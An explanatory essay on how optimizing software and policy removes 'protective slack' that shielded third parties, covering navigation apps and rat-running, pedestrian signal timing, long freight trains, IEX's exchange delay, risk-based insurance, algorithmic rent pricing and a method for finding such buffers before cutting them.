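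The experiment did not compare callers who had agents with callers who had none, so any conclusion about people without agents is an inference. A patient with a routine appointment depends on an agent that works for somebody else. When Opus 5's agents failed an urgent patient, they had often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. That reluctance hurt the urgent patient but protected the routine one. The new instructions pushed agents to move routine appointments, which makes it essential that they rebook the displaced patients. In the simulation, the score counted whether the displaced patient got another appointment. A real booking service that judged its agents only by their own users' appointments would give them no reason to check this.

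A coordinator would not necessarily protect outsiders either. It serves all the callers it knows about, but it does not know about patients who have not called yet. If it fills every opening in the clinic's calendar for its users, someone who phones in the afternoon may find no appointments left.

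## Quiet streets and clear crossings: slack in roads and railways

Many residential streets stayed quiet because most drivers didn't know the shortcuts through them. Unlike the gap between two bus runs, which appears in a timetable, this buffer wasn't recorded in any document. Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) describes how, before mobile apps, a few people knew the back way but most kept to the freeways and main roads that planners had intended for them. A navigation app removes the protection this gave residents by giving every driver a local's knowledge of the streets.

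### A thousand cars and two roads

Suppose 1,000 cars an hour travel between two suburbs. The main road takes 10 + x/100 minutes when x cars an hour use it, and a side street lined with houses always takes 15 minutes. If nobody knows about the side street, every trip takes 20 minutes.

Once every driver has a navigation app, drivers switch to the side street as long as the main road takes more than 15 minutes, because switching saves them time. They stop when 10 + x/100 = 15, which leaves x = 500 cars on the main road. The other 500 cars pass the houses, and everyone's trip takes 15 minutes.

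An optimizer that minimized total driving time would send even more cars that way. It would choose x to minimize

x(10 + x/100) + 15(1,000 − x),

which is lowest at x = 250, with 750 cars on the side street. When 500 cars are on the main road, each one slows the others by a hundredth of a minute, or about five minutes in all. Moving one of them costs its driver nothing and saves the others those five minutes. The optimizer keeps moving cars until the main road takes 12.5 minutes, when the next driver to move would lose as much time as the others gained.

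Neither calculation includes the residents. Suppose the combined harm to them from each passing car is equivalent to r minutes of driving. Adding r(1,000 − x) to the total moves the best x to 250 + 50r. If r is 10, the main road should carry 750 cars and the side street 250.

| Cars on side street | Minutes on main road | Total driving minutes | Cost to residents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
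| 250 | 17.5 | 16,875 | 2,500 | 19,375 |
| 500 | 15 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 750 | 12.5 | 14,375 | 7,500 | 21,875 |

At this value of r, the apps produce no net gain, because the 5,000 minutes that drivers save equal what the residents lose. Minimizing driving time makes the combined total worse than when nobody knew the short cut. These results depend on r. At r = 5, the drivers' own choices happen to be best for everyone together, and at 15 or above no car should use the side street.

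Ten minutes is a high figure, but some streets could reach it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Traffic Externalities*, Kashner and Ross (2024) estimated traffic on every street in greater Boston in 2010 and 2018 and related the changes to house prices. The median household would pay about $3.50 to avoid one more car trip a month on its street, and a household at the 90th percentile about $32. These sums come from house prices, so each is a single payment for a permanent change. At 5 percent interest, $3.50 equals about 1.5 cents per passing car. Forty median households would together lose 58 cents per car, equivalent to little more than a minute of driving at $30 an hour. Forty households at the 90th percentile would lose the equivalent of nearly 11 minutes.

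A constant r also hides how much the effect of added traffic depends on how busy the street already is. Kashner and Ross found that moving a house from a street at the 25th percentile of traffic to one at the 75th lowers its value by 20 percent. Adding the same number of trips to a street already at the 75th percentile lowers it by only 2.7 percent. The first few hundred cars on a quiet street therefore do most of the damage, unlike in a hospital, where the last few empty beds matter most.

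### What researchers have measured

Real drivers don't switch roads to save a few seconds. The University of Florida's *How Do Drivers Change Their Routes When Using Navigation Apps?* (2021) summarizes a survey of 237 people by Georgia Tech researchers, in which drivers wanted to save three to five minutes before they would change routes. With that threshold, the side street in the example would get between zero and 200 cars instead of 500, so habit still protects residents to some extent. Habit is weaker among drivers new to an area, who have no usual route, and the drivers surveyed used apps most often for first-time trips. Still, 46 percent used them on their regular commute.

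A small share of drivers using navigation apps can be enough to redirect traffic. *Integration of Information Patterns* (2017) modelled Pasadena, California, where a freeway runs between two parallel city roads. Without apps, most traffic stayed on the freeway. As more drivers used apps, more left the freeway, and travel times on the routes evened out once about 17 percent of drivers used them. The extra traffic went to city roads full of traffic lights and stop signs, though not necessarily to residential streets.

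A more recent simulation suggests the opposite. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome, using routes recommended by Google Maps, TomTom and other services. When every driver followed the recommendations, the number of road segments that any vehicle used fell by up to 14 percent, and traffic shifted toward highways and major arteries. In Florence, those large roads' share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18 to 36 percent. If real traffic behaves like this, apps make many side streets quieter.

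However, the simulation probably misses much of what residents complain about. It used typical traffic conditions, so no app sent drivers around a fresh accident, and it left out Waze. Simulated drivers without an app took close to the fastest route, with small random errors, so they already knew the back streets fairly well, unlike the drivers whose ignorance used to keep those streets quiet.

Revised official figures give little support to the idea that navigation apps greatly increased traffic on London's side streets in general. Earlier figures had seemed to show the harm nationally. Reid (2020), in *‘Rat-running’ increases on residential UK streets as experts blame satnav apps*, reported official figures in which traffic on London's smallest classified roads had doubled since 2008. The government then checked its method, including its handling of GPS data. The Department for Transport's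 *Minor road traffic estimates review* revised a published 26 percent rise in minor-road traffic across Great Britain between 2009 and 2019. The Independent's *Department for Transport data used for low-traffic schemes revised down* gives the new figure as 10 percent. In London, a reported rise of almost 60 percent was revised to no rise. Some London streets may still have gained cars while others lost them, which an average would not show.

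### What residents report

Navigation apps draw many complaints. Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic jam by GPS*, screened 3,052 news articles and kept 90 that each described a separate local problem blamed on navigation technology. Fifty-nine involved traffic redirected onto residential routes or short cuts, nine involved accidents and eight involved noise or air pollution. The articles show what kinds of harm people attribute to apps but not how common those harms are, and newspapers have little reason to report on streets that lost traffic.

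Los Angeles has produced several of the best-known complaints. *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes* (Segarra, 2018) reports that residents of one of the city's steepest streets blamed apps for a string of crashes. The AI Incident Database records council member David Ryu's objection that a street designed for local use was carrying more than 650 cars an hour and that residents were stuck in their driveways. Neither account compares traffic before and after the apps arrived.

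In *You Can Get There From Here*, published in Communications of the ACM, the police chief of Newtown, Connecticut, estimates that Hall Lane, which is barely wide enough for two small cars to pass, carries 125 to 150 vehicles on an ordinary day. Whenever there was a delay on the nearby interstate, apps sent about 600 drivers down the lane. At least three heavy vehicles got stuck and needed towing. The difference between ordinary days and days with a delay makes it plausible that apps caused the extra traffic, though some of those drivers would presumably have left the interstate anyway.

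### Putting the friction back

Newtown made Hall Lane one-way, which so far has stopped the problem without moving it to neighbouring streets. Berkeley, California, placed giant flowerpots in some intersections. Jane Macfarlane, a transport researcher there, explains that cars then slow down, and once the app's data include the lower speeds, it becomes less likely to route drivers along the street.

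In the two-road example, speed bumps that added 2.5 minutes to the side street would cut its traffic from 500 cars to 250, the best level when r is 10. But everyone's trip would then take 17.5 minutes. Drivers would lose 2,500 minutes and residents would gain 2,500, so the bumps would only shift the burden from residents to drivers. A charge that drivers valued at 2.5 minutes would produce the same flow without slowing the side street, saving 625 minutes of driving compared with the bumps.

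Leonia, New Jersey, went further and closed many streets to through traffic at commuting times, with heavy fines for nonresidents, according to Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse*. Neighbouring towns did the same, and local businesses suffered.

London has much better evidence on what happens when through traffic stops. Its *low-traffic neighbourhoods* use barriers and cameras to keep drivers from cutting through residential streets. *Low Traffic Neighbourhoods in London reduce road traffic injuries* (Furlong, Fevyer and colleagues, 2025) is a controlled before-and-after study of police injury records for 113 of these schemes, 27 of which councils later removed. According to Planetizen's *London Low-Traffic Neighborhoods See 35% Drop in Road Injuries*, injuries fell by 35 percent and the schemes prevented more than 600 injuries. Where councils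 removed the schemes, injuries returned to their earlier level, which makes a coincidence unlikely. The study covers all through traffic, whether or not an app sent it, so it shows how much safer quiet streets are but not how much of that safety apps have removed.

Closing a side street may only push its traffic past other people's homes. Because traffic lowers house prices, people with less money are more likely to live on the main road, and they may end up with more noise so that richer households can have less. The London injury records don't cover fumes, noise or sleep, but they show that cyclists and motorcyclists also had fewer injuries on the roads around the schemes. Furlong said in road.cc's *London low-traffic neighbourhoods cut deaths and serious injuries by a third* that the evidence does not support fears about nearby main roads becoming more dangerous. *Removing through traffic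 on minor roads* (Furlong et al., 2025) suggests that injuries fell on these surrounding roads because fewer vehicles turn in and out of the side streets.

The two-road calculation can include those households. If each car on the main road does harm equal to m minutes to the people living there, the best x becomes 250 + 50(r − m), so only the difference between r and m matters. If both are 10, the best plan again sends 750 cars down the side street. The Boston figures suggest that m is usually much smaller than r for any one household, since an extra car does about a seventh as much damage on a busy street. But if the main road has blocks of flats with seven times as many households, the total harm per car is about the same on both streets. House prices also reflect what people can afford to pay for quiet, so they understate harm to the poor. A council that closes a side street should therefore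 count the people on the main road before assuming that the closure does more good than harm.

### Green time for people on foot

Traffic signals divide time between people who want to use the same piece of road. Adaptive signals, including AI-controlled ones, detect vehicles with sensors and typically adjust green times to reduce vehicles' delays, stops or queues. Pedestrians usually enter this calculation by pressing a button, which registers that somebody is waiting but not how many people are, so thirty schoolchildren count the same as one adult.

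Signal timing normally treats pedestrian crossing time as a constraint. If a road is 70 feet wide and an engineer assumes a walking speed of 3.5 feet per second, a common American standard, pedestrians must get at least 20 seconds to cross. Someone with a walking frame who covers 2.5 feet per second needs 28 seconds. An old fixed timer may have given 30 seconds, only because nobody had shortened it to match the light traffic on the side road. An adaptive controller could cut this to 20, which satisfies the constraint but leaves the slow walker 20 feet from the far kerb when the time runs out.

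Waiting time often has no constraint at all. If a signal repeats every C seconds and pedestrians can't start crossing for R of them, someone who arrives at random has a chance of R/C of having to wait, and then waits R/2 on average. The overall average wait is

R² / (2C).

If pedestrians can start crossing during 15 seconds of each 60-second signal cycle, then R, the time when they can't start, is 45 seconds and their average wait is about 17 seconds. Doubling the cycle to 120 seconds while keeping the same 15 seconds for crossing raises R to 105 seconds and the average wait to about 46 seconds.

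Longer cycles help drivers on a busy road because every change of the lights wastes some time. If each cycle wastes ten seconds, doubling its length from 60 to 120 seconds cuts the wasted share from 17 percent to 8. An optimizer that counts only vehicles will therefore tend to choose the longer cycle when traffic is heavy. Engineers can avoid this by minimizing the delay of people instead of vehicles, or by capping the pedestrian wait. Measuring people's delay properly requires a sensor that can count the pedestrians waiting at the kerb.

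### Longer trains at level crossings

American freight railroads have changed how long people spend at crossings for a different reason. Under *precision scheduled railroading*, large railroads run longer trains between major terminals and have cut back on the big yards where they sort cars. According to the National Academies' *Long Freight Trains* (2024), a study that Congress requested, longer trains can move the same tonnage with fewer crews, locomotives and departures. Average train length at two railroads grew by about 25 percent from 2008 to 2017. By 2021, about a quarter of all trains were longer than 7,500 feet, or roughly 1.5 miles, and some were nearly 14,000 feet.

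Shorter trains left some slack along the line because they fit into the yards and sidings that railroads built decades ago, where they could wait without blocking a road. A long train has fewer places to stop clear of crossings. If it blocks one, the crew can split the train to open a gap, but they have to walk farther and the air brakes take longer to restore, so splitting it may become impractical. A long train is also more likely to block several crossings at once, which removes the obvious detour.

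The railroads and their trade association told the National Academies committee that longer trains should mean fewer trains, and so fewer blocked crossings. Union Pacific added that its monitoring had found no correlation among train length, how long crossings stayed blocked and the number of notifications it received.

The first argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the length of each blockage matters as well as the number. At 20 miles per hour, a one-mile train takes 3 minutes to pass a crossing and a two-mile train takes 6. Suppose ten cars a minute reach the crossing. Each short train holds up 30 cars for an average of 1.5 minutes, so two short trains cause 90 minutes of waiting. One long train holds up 60 cars for an average of 3 minutes, causing 180 minutes of waiting. An ambulance is equally likely to meet a closed crossing in either case, but its average wait doubles. Fewer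 gate movements and any reduction in the total number of trains would offset part of this.

The worst harm comes from trains that stop. In Hammond, Indiana, where a train could block five or six intersections, children climbed between and under stopped freight cars to get to school. Norfolk Southern took action after video of this drew national attention, but the improvement was temporary. The mayor of Barrington, Illinois, described emergency responders delayed for hours. In Bensenville, Illinois, blocked crossings used to delay fire engines by 8 to 12 minutes by forcing them onto another road. The village built a second fire station on the other side of the tracks, and response times along the affected road are now under 4 minutes. Its fire chief said long trains were one of the reasons it needed the station, so local taxpayers have paid to replace protection that a clear crossing used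 to give them for free.

Sensor data confirm that long blockages are common in some places. From June to August 2023, sensors at seven crossings in Houston recorded 11,700 blockages. Of these, 20 percent lasted more than ten minutes, an average of between three and four a day at each crossing. At three crossings in Jacksonville, Florida, only 6 percent of 3,440 blockages lasted that long. The committee had chosen crossings near rail yards, so these are not national averages, and the data could not show whether longer trains caused more of the delay.

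The evidence from complaints is weaker still. The public has sent the Federal Railroad Administration more than 91,800 reports of blocked crossings since 2019, but the total depends partly on who knows about the reporting system, and nobody can match the reports to train lengths. An earlier review by the Government Accountability Office found that complaints had risen as trains grew longer, but reached no conclusion about the cause. The National Academies committee wrote that it "cannot confirm" whether longer trains had made blockages better or worse overall, though they may be making blockages worse in some locations. Local physical causes, such as a train that doesn't fit in its yard, are easy to see, but the size of the national effect is unknown.

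Railroads also face little pressure to find out. Ohio law barred them from blocking a road for more than five minutes, but in 2022 the state's supreme court ruled that only the federal government could regulate the matter. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. There was no federal rule on blocked crossings to replace the state law. The committee recommended that Congress require railroads to report long blockages automatically and let the Federal Railroad Administration fine them for problematic ones. After a merger, regulators required one railroad, CPKC, to report blockages caused by the added traffic. It reported none around Bensenville, apparently because it left out tracks it used but did not own.

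### When AI agents choose the road

In the two-road example, informed drivers spread out until neither road was faster. AI agents may fail to do this. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 agents built on the same small GPT model chose daily between two identical roads. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip.

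When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the agents split fairly evenly and averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch to that road. Average travel time rose to 95 minutes. About 96 percent of the agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently to avoid the expected rush to the other one. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The pattern lasted through all 100 rounds of the longest runs.

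Groups of 20 people who received the same warning averaged 62 minutes, because some habitually followed it and others habitually went against it. Ezaki and colleagues then tested groups of 20 that mixed people and agents, keeping the warning in place throughout.

| Agents in the group | People's average, minutes | Agents' average, minutes | Whole group, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
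| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

People learned to take the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents in the group, people chose that road 91 percent of the time. Their trips took well under the 60 minutes that an even split would have given, while the agents' trips took about 20 minutes over it. If those trips had been real, the people who had delegated the choice would have been delayed, and people without an agent would have benefited.

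How far this carries over to other models is uncertain. The same warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Turning on reasoning in the original model brought the average down to between 70 and 75 minutes. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess each other.

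The game had no residents beside either road, but if the road the agents avoided were a residential street, their mistake would keep it quiet, much as drivers' ignorance once did. The quiet might not last, because the mistake is easy to correct. When the researchers gave the warning to only 5 of the 20 agents and sent the rest plain travel times, the average travel time fell to 65 minutes and traffic spread across both roads.

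## Delays, costs and pooling that protect people in markets

The speed bumps in the two-road example slowed the side street but left it open to every driver. *Friction*, the kind of slack that makes an act slow or costly, works the same way in markets. People act when they expect to gain more than they spend, so a small cost stops acts that are barely worthwhile.

Suppose a company holds 10,000 old debts of £30 each, but sues nobody because taking a debtor to court costs £40 in staff time. Then it buys software that prepares a claim for £2, and every debt the company can prove becomes worth pursuing. The cost of suing had protected the debtors, and they lose that protection even though the law of debt has not changed. Up to 10,000 new cases may also delay hearings for third parties at the same court who, unlike the debtors, never had a contract with the company.

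The same £40 used to stop a customer from suing a company that owed her £30. Cheap software removes that obstacle too, so removing an obstacle can help one group and hurt another.

### Adding inefficiency on purpose

Some engineers add friction deliberately. *Desirable Inefficiency*, a 2018 law review article by Ohm and Frankle, calls a system desirably inefficient if it uses more time, energy or space than it needs to solve a *basic problem* because its designers also want it to solve an *enhanced problem*. A machine can check whether a system has solved the basic problem, but judging the enhanced one takes human values or discretion. For example, delivering email is a basic problem, but delivering it while keeping out spam is an enhanced one, since people disagree about what counts as spam.

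An ordinary trade-off, such as a large car burning extra fuel to carry extra cargo, doesn't qualify, because anyone can measure both the fuel and the cargo. Ohm and Frankle also expect economists to object that their examples are efficient solutions to a broader problem. That seems right, but the label is still useful because an optimizer given only the basic problem will treat the delay as waste.

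Their cases include the iPhone's passcode lock. In the version they describe, the first four wrong guesses bring no delay, so an owner who mistypes twice doesn't have to wait. The fifth brings a wait of one minute, the sixth five minutes, the seventh and eighth 15 minutes each, and the ninth an hour. If every later guess also brought an hour's wait, a thief would need more than a year to try all 10,000 four-digit codes.

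A proposal from the early 1990s would have made computers solve a small puzzle before sending each email. If the puzzle took ten seconds, someone who sent 30 emails a day would use five minutes of computer time. A spammer sending 1,000 a minute would need about 167 computers running constantly. Bitcoin applies the same idea to its shared record of payments. The whole network takes about ten minutes on average to solve each puzzle, which gives news of each update time to spread before the next one.

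Ohm and Frankle argue that engineers turn to such designs when an efficient one would fail to protect a value, such as fairness or trust, that they can't write directly into code. Most of the designers in their cases worked for private firms and had a market incentive to act, since a phone that resists thieves, for example, is easier to sell. That incentive is much weaker when the friction protects someone who will never buy the product. All of Ohm and Frankle's cases are also deliberate, so somebody knows what each delay is for, whereas nobody had designed the £40 of staff time to protect debtors.

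### A delay of 350 microseconds

Their best-known example is the American stock exchange IEX. Stock exchanges depend on *market makers*, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell shares. Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares on IEX at $50.00, and the price on another exchange rises to $50.05. News of the change takes 185 to 341 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. A trader with faster equipment than the market maker can use *latency arbitrage*, buying the shares at the old price and reselling them for a profit of $50.

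Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a federal appeals court opinion, explains how IEX tries to prevent it:

1. The fast trader sees the price move elsewhere and sends IEX an order to buy at $50.00.
2. The order enters a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds.
3. Price data from the other exchanges reach IEX without passing through the coil.
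4. If those data suggest that the price is about to change, IEX's software cancels the market maker's offer or changes its price.
5. The trader's order arrives and finds nothing for sale at $50.00.

The delay would not protect this offer without the software, because the market maker's own updates also have to pass through the coil. In *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2020), the SEC, the federal securities regulator, states that until then the delay by itself had protected only "pegged" orders, whose prices IEX adjusts automatically to follow the market. Ohm and Frankle, writing two years earlier, attributed more of the protection to the coil.

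They also asked why IEX used 38 miles of cable when a line or two of code could have produced the same delay. They answered that the cable is harder to remove or bypass in secret, because an outsider can trace it and time the orders going through it.

### Do exchange delays help?

IEX's own data suggest that fast traders target outdated prices. In September 2019, its software judged prices unstable for an average of 1.64 seconds per stock per day, or 0.007 percent of trading hours. Yet 33.7 percent of the orders ready to trade immediately arrived in those moments, and few traders other than the fastest could time their orders so precisely.

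Citadel Securities, a large trading firm that opposed the change, replied that ordinary investors would suffer too. In May 2020, 15 percent of the orders it sent to IEX to fill retail customers' trades arrived while the software was classifying prices as unstable. Citadel suggested that this can happen when a broker splits a large customer order among several exchanges. The software, which has no information about why someone is buying, can treat the purchases elsewhere as the start of a price change, and IEX then withdraws its offer before the customer's order arrives. An anonymous commenter alleged instead that Citadel chose to send the orders at those moments.

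*Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) compares stocks that had begun trading on IEX as a full exchange with stocks that had not, since IEX switched them in alphabetical order of symbol. Trading costs fell on average, and fell most for stocks that people already traded heavily on IEX. Market makers also lost less to better-informed traders. The evidence on how well prices reflected new information was mixed. Hu found signs that the changes may stem from a lower risk in splitting orders among exchanges, so the delay may not be the only cause.

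A different kind of delay had worse results in Canada. In 2015, TSX Alpha, an exchange in Toronto, introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds for orders that accept a posted price. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that fast market makers used the extra time to watch other exchanges and withdraw their offers, which raised their profits at the expense of other market makers and the market as a whole. However, other research on the same exchange found mild improvements in market quality. TSX later replaced the random delay with a fixed delay of one millisecond.

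Delays may also fail to stop firms from spending on speed. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) found that participants in a laboratory market invested as much in faster technology when all orders were delayed as when none were. They invested less when the delay was one-sided, and less still when that delay was longer. IEX's system is a hybrid because it delays everyone's orders but not its own price changes.

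Citadel went to court twice to stop IEX from using this system and lost both times, over shares in 2022 and over options in May 2026. (An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell a security at a set price.) Citadel's lawyer argued that the rule favours "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). The objection has some merit, because market makers are not defenceless. But market makers who expect losses from latency arbitrage offer everyone worse prices, so protecting them can benefit ordinary investors.

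The 2026 ruling is weak evidence that the delay works for options. The court asked only whether the SEC had acted reasonably. IEX had no options exchange yet, so it had no trading data from one, and the SEC relied largely on comments from market participants and its experience with shares.

Nearly everyone in this dispute participates in the market. Investors are its customers even when a broker places their orders, and a pension fund is supposed to act for its members. IEX's delay resembles protective slack because a designer who cared only about speed would remove it, but it mostly determines how traders divide gains among themselves. Its effect on the whole market is probably also modest, because IEX handles only about 3 percent of American share trading.

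### Shared premiums and better prediction

Insurance also depends on a friction, the cost of finding out who is likely to make a claim. Suppose 1,000 people want cover. Nine in ten have expected losses of 100 a year and one in ten has expected losses of 1,100. An insurer that can't tell them apart, and has no other costs or profit, charges everyone

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,100 = 200.

Now suppose software predicts each person's risk perfectly.

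| | People | Shared premium | Premium with perfect prediction | Change for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 900 | 200 | 100 | −90,000 |
| High risk | 100 | 200 | 1,100 | +90,000 |

The group's total losses are 200,000 in both cases, because prediction doesn't prevent any fires or illnesses here. It moves 90,000 of the cost from 900 people to the other 100, who each pay five and a half times as much as before.

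Real predictions are imperfect, so some low-risk people lose too. Suppose the software labels 100 people high risk but is right about only half of them. The insurer charges everyone with that label 600, the group's average loss. The 50 mislabeled people then pay three times the old shared premium. The other 900 customers, including 50 high-risk people the software missed, pay about 156 each.

The case for prediction starts from the fact that a shared premium may not last. If low-risk customers know their own risk and will pay no more than 150 for cover, they won't buy at 200. Only the high-risk customers remain, and the premium rises to 1,100 anyway. This is called *adverse selection*, and it leaves 900 people without insurance they would gladly have bought at 110. The original insurer faces the same problem if a rival can identify the low-risk customers and offer them a lower price. Pooling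 therefore needs something to sustain it, such as a law that makes everyone buy cover, a subsidy, or shared ignorance of who is at risk.

Accurate prices also reward people for reducing their risk. Suppose a high-risk customer could spend 300 a year on precautions that cut the expected loss from 1,100 to 500. Society would gain 300. If 1,000 people shared the premium equally, the customer's own bill would fall by only 0.60, compared with 600 under individual pricing.

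Evidence from car insurance supports this argument. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied a large American insurer that offered discounts to drivers who let it track their driving for a short time. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who did became about 30 percent safer while the insurer was tracking them. That benefits pedestrians and other drivers, who are not parties to the policy. Here, pooling may have harmed outsiders by keeping premiums low for careless drivers. The incentive disappears, however, when people can't change what the insurer measures, such as their age or genes.

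The clearest evidence on who loses from machine learning comes from lending, where interest rates also depend on predicted risk. *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, applied older statistical methods and machine learning to American mortgages. The machine learning models predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch. The study compared models on past loans, and the same pattern may not hold in insurance.

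High-risk people are the insurer's customers or would like to be, and the third parties are those who depend on high-risk people being insured. If a driver who faces a premium of 1,100 drives uninsured, an injured cyclist may have nobody to claim from. If a parent can't afford life insurance, the children bear the risk.

### Empty flats and discounts

Landlords have also begun to use software for decisions they once made by habit. Suppose the manager of 100 flats dislikes seeing any of them empty. She charges $1,500 a month, offers discounts when lettings slow down, and keeps 98 flats full, which brings in $147,000 a month. Software that varies the number of empty flats along with the rent finds that at $1,560 she would let only 95 flats but collect $148,200.

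The landlord gains $1,200 a month. The 95 remaining tenants pay a total of $5,700 more, and three households have to live elsewhere. The building now has more empty flats, but its tenants have less protection. They had benefited from a manager who would rather cut the rent than leave a flat empty. Cyert and March described this kind of slack when they noted that firms often charge less than they could.

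ProPublica reported in 2022 that the former chief executive of RealPage, a Texas company that sells such software, had told investors about a similar change at a large landlord. The landlord used to aim for 97 or 98 percent occupancy. With the software, it found that it earned more by raising rents and letting occupancy fall to between 94 and 96 percent.

Most of the legal dispute concerns a different harm, which arises when competing landlords raise rents together. Suppose the landlord in the example raises the rent again, to $1,620. If nearby landlords don't raise theirs, tenants leave for cheaper flats, only 90 of the landlord's flats stay let, and income falls to $145,800. If they do, tenants have fewer cheaper alternatives, 94 flats stay let, and income rises to $152,280. The landlord could find the increase to $1,560 by carefully studying one building's accounts, but the increase to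 $1,620 raises income only if competitors raise their rents too, so it depends on market power.

Beginning in late 2022, renters filed class actions that accused RealPage and roughly 50 big landlords and property managers of using the software to push up rents together. The federal government and several states also sued. RealPage has denied wrongdoing.

Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found evidence of both effects in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024). Buildings that used pricing software raised rents more than others when demand was strong and cut them more when it was weak, which is consistent with the software removing habit and delay from pricing. But their prices were also more consistent with coordination between landlords than with independent competition, and the estimated markup from coordination was about $25 a month per flat. The White House Council of Economic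 Advisers (2024) estimated that anticompetitive pricing cost renters in buildings with the software about $70 a month. Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been otherwise, and they differ enough to leave the size of the harm uncertain.

The class actions ended in October 2026, when a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Public authorities have collected smaller sums. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports penalties from one landlord, and its *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* describes settlements with the District of Columbia.

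Settlements do not establish that the software raised rents, and some claims continue. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the jury trial in the District's remaining case, Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports. A group of states is also still suing RealPage, which argues that its settlement with the federal government has made their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

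Tenants in buildings that use the software are customers, and the class actions sought compensation for renters. Higher rents also affect third parties, who have no contract with these landlords. When rents rise in large managed buildings, more people look for flats elsewhere, so other landlords can charge more even if they have never used the software. The third parties include those landlords' tenants, workers who end up commuting farther, and councils that house people who can't find an affordable flat. These effects follow from supply and demand, but the rent estimates don't fully measure them.

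The federal settlement deals mainly with coordination. Under terms the Justice Department announced in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' private data when its software sets a rent, and may train its models on that data only once the data is at least a year old. If those terms work, they should make the rise to $1,620 harder to sustain. They don't stop a landlord from using its own records to find that charging $1,560 with five flats empty earns more than charging $1,500 with two empty.

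## How to find protective slack before it is removed

The delivery firm owns ten vans but needs only eight with its new software, so a manager proposes selling the other two. When the firm sold two vans before, nobody in the office knew about the medicine runs. A search before this sale could uncover them, but someone has to be responsible for doing it.

### The burden of proof

In *The Thing* (1929), G. K. Chesterton describes a reformer who finds a gate across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. In *Chesterton's fence*, Zarncke and Bloom draw from this passage the principle that nobody should reform an arrangement before understanding the reasoning behind it.

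This rule puts the burden of proof on the manager, who has to explain why the firm has the vans before she can sell them. Otherwise, the villagers would have to show that the vans matter, and they don't know that the firm is thinking of selling any. It seems right to put the burden on the manager, because she knows about the sale, can read the records and will get the credit for the saving.

The rule works badly for fences that never had a protective purpose. Suppose the paperwork shows that the firm bought the vans for a contract that fell through. The manager sees that this reason no longer applies and sells them. She has followed the rule, but the villages still lose their protection, because nobody bought the vans with them in mind. Conversely, if someone bought a van on a whim, a firm that applied the rule strictly would keep it for ever, because no search would turn up a reason. Some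 fences also had a purpose that deserves no respect, such as keeping a poorer neighbour's cattle away from water.

Asking what the vans do now, and for whom, is more useful. The manager also needs to limit the search, or it could go on forever. The harder a cut is to undo, the longer the search should take. The firm can replace a van in a few weeks, so a few days of asking around may be enough. But if a flood comes during those weeks, the new van will arrive too late for anyone who needed insulin.

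### Six steps at the depot

The manager starts by listing every buffer that the plan would shrink. Resources with a shadow price of zero make a good first draft, since the software assigns no value to having more of them. The plan usually shrinks more buffers than it lists. Selling two vans, for example, also means fewer drivers on each shift, less diesel in the tank and tighter rounds.

Next, she asks who uses each buffer, or is safer because of it, on an ordinary day and on a bad one. The depot's utilization figure won't show this, because it averages the bad days with all the others, but dated fuel receipts might. If she compares them with the river's level, she may find two vans that hardly moved all year but covered 90 miles on each of three flood days. The drivers can tell her why. If the buffer is a friction, there are no records of the acts it prevents, so she would have to ask who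 would do more of something if it became easier, and who would be affected.

For each group she finds, she then checks whether anyone records what happens to it. Her notes might look like this:

| What the plan shrinks | Who benefits on an ordinary day | Who benefits on a bad day | Who records the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vans | Nobody | Villagers who need medicine in a flood | The village surgery, perhaps |
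| Two drivers on each shift | Drivers who want a day off | The same villagers, since a van needs a driver | Nobody |
| A week's extra diesel | Nobody | A care home that borrows fuel for its generator | The care home |
| Ten spare minutes per round | Housebound people whom drivers check on | Anyone a driver finds ill | Nobody |

If nobody keeps records, the firm has to start a log before the cut. Otherwise it will have no baseline to measure the change against.

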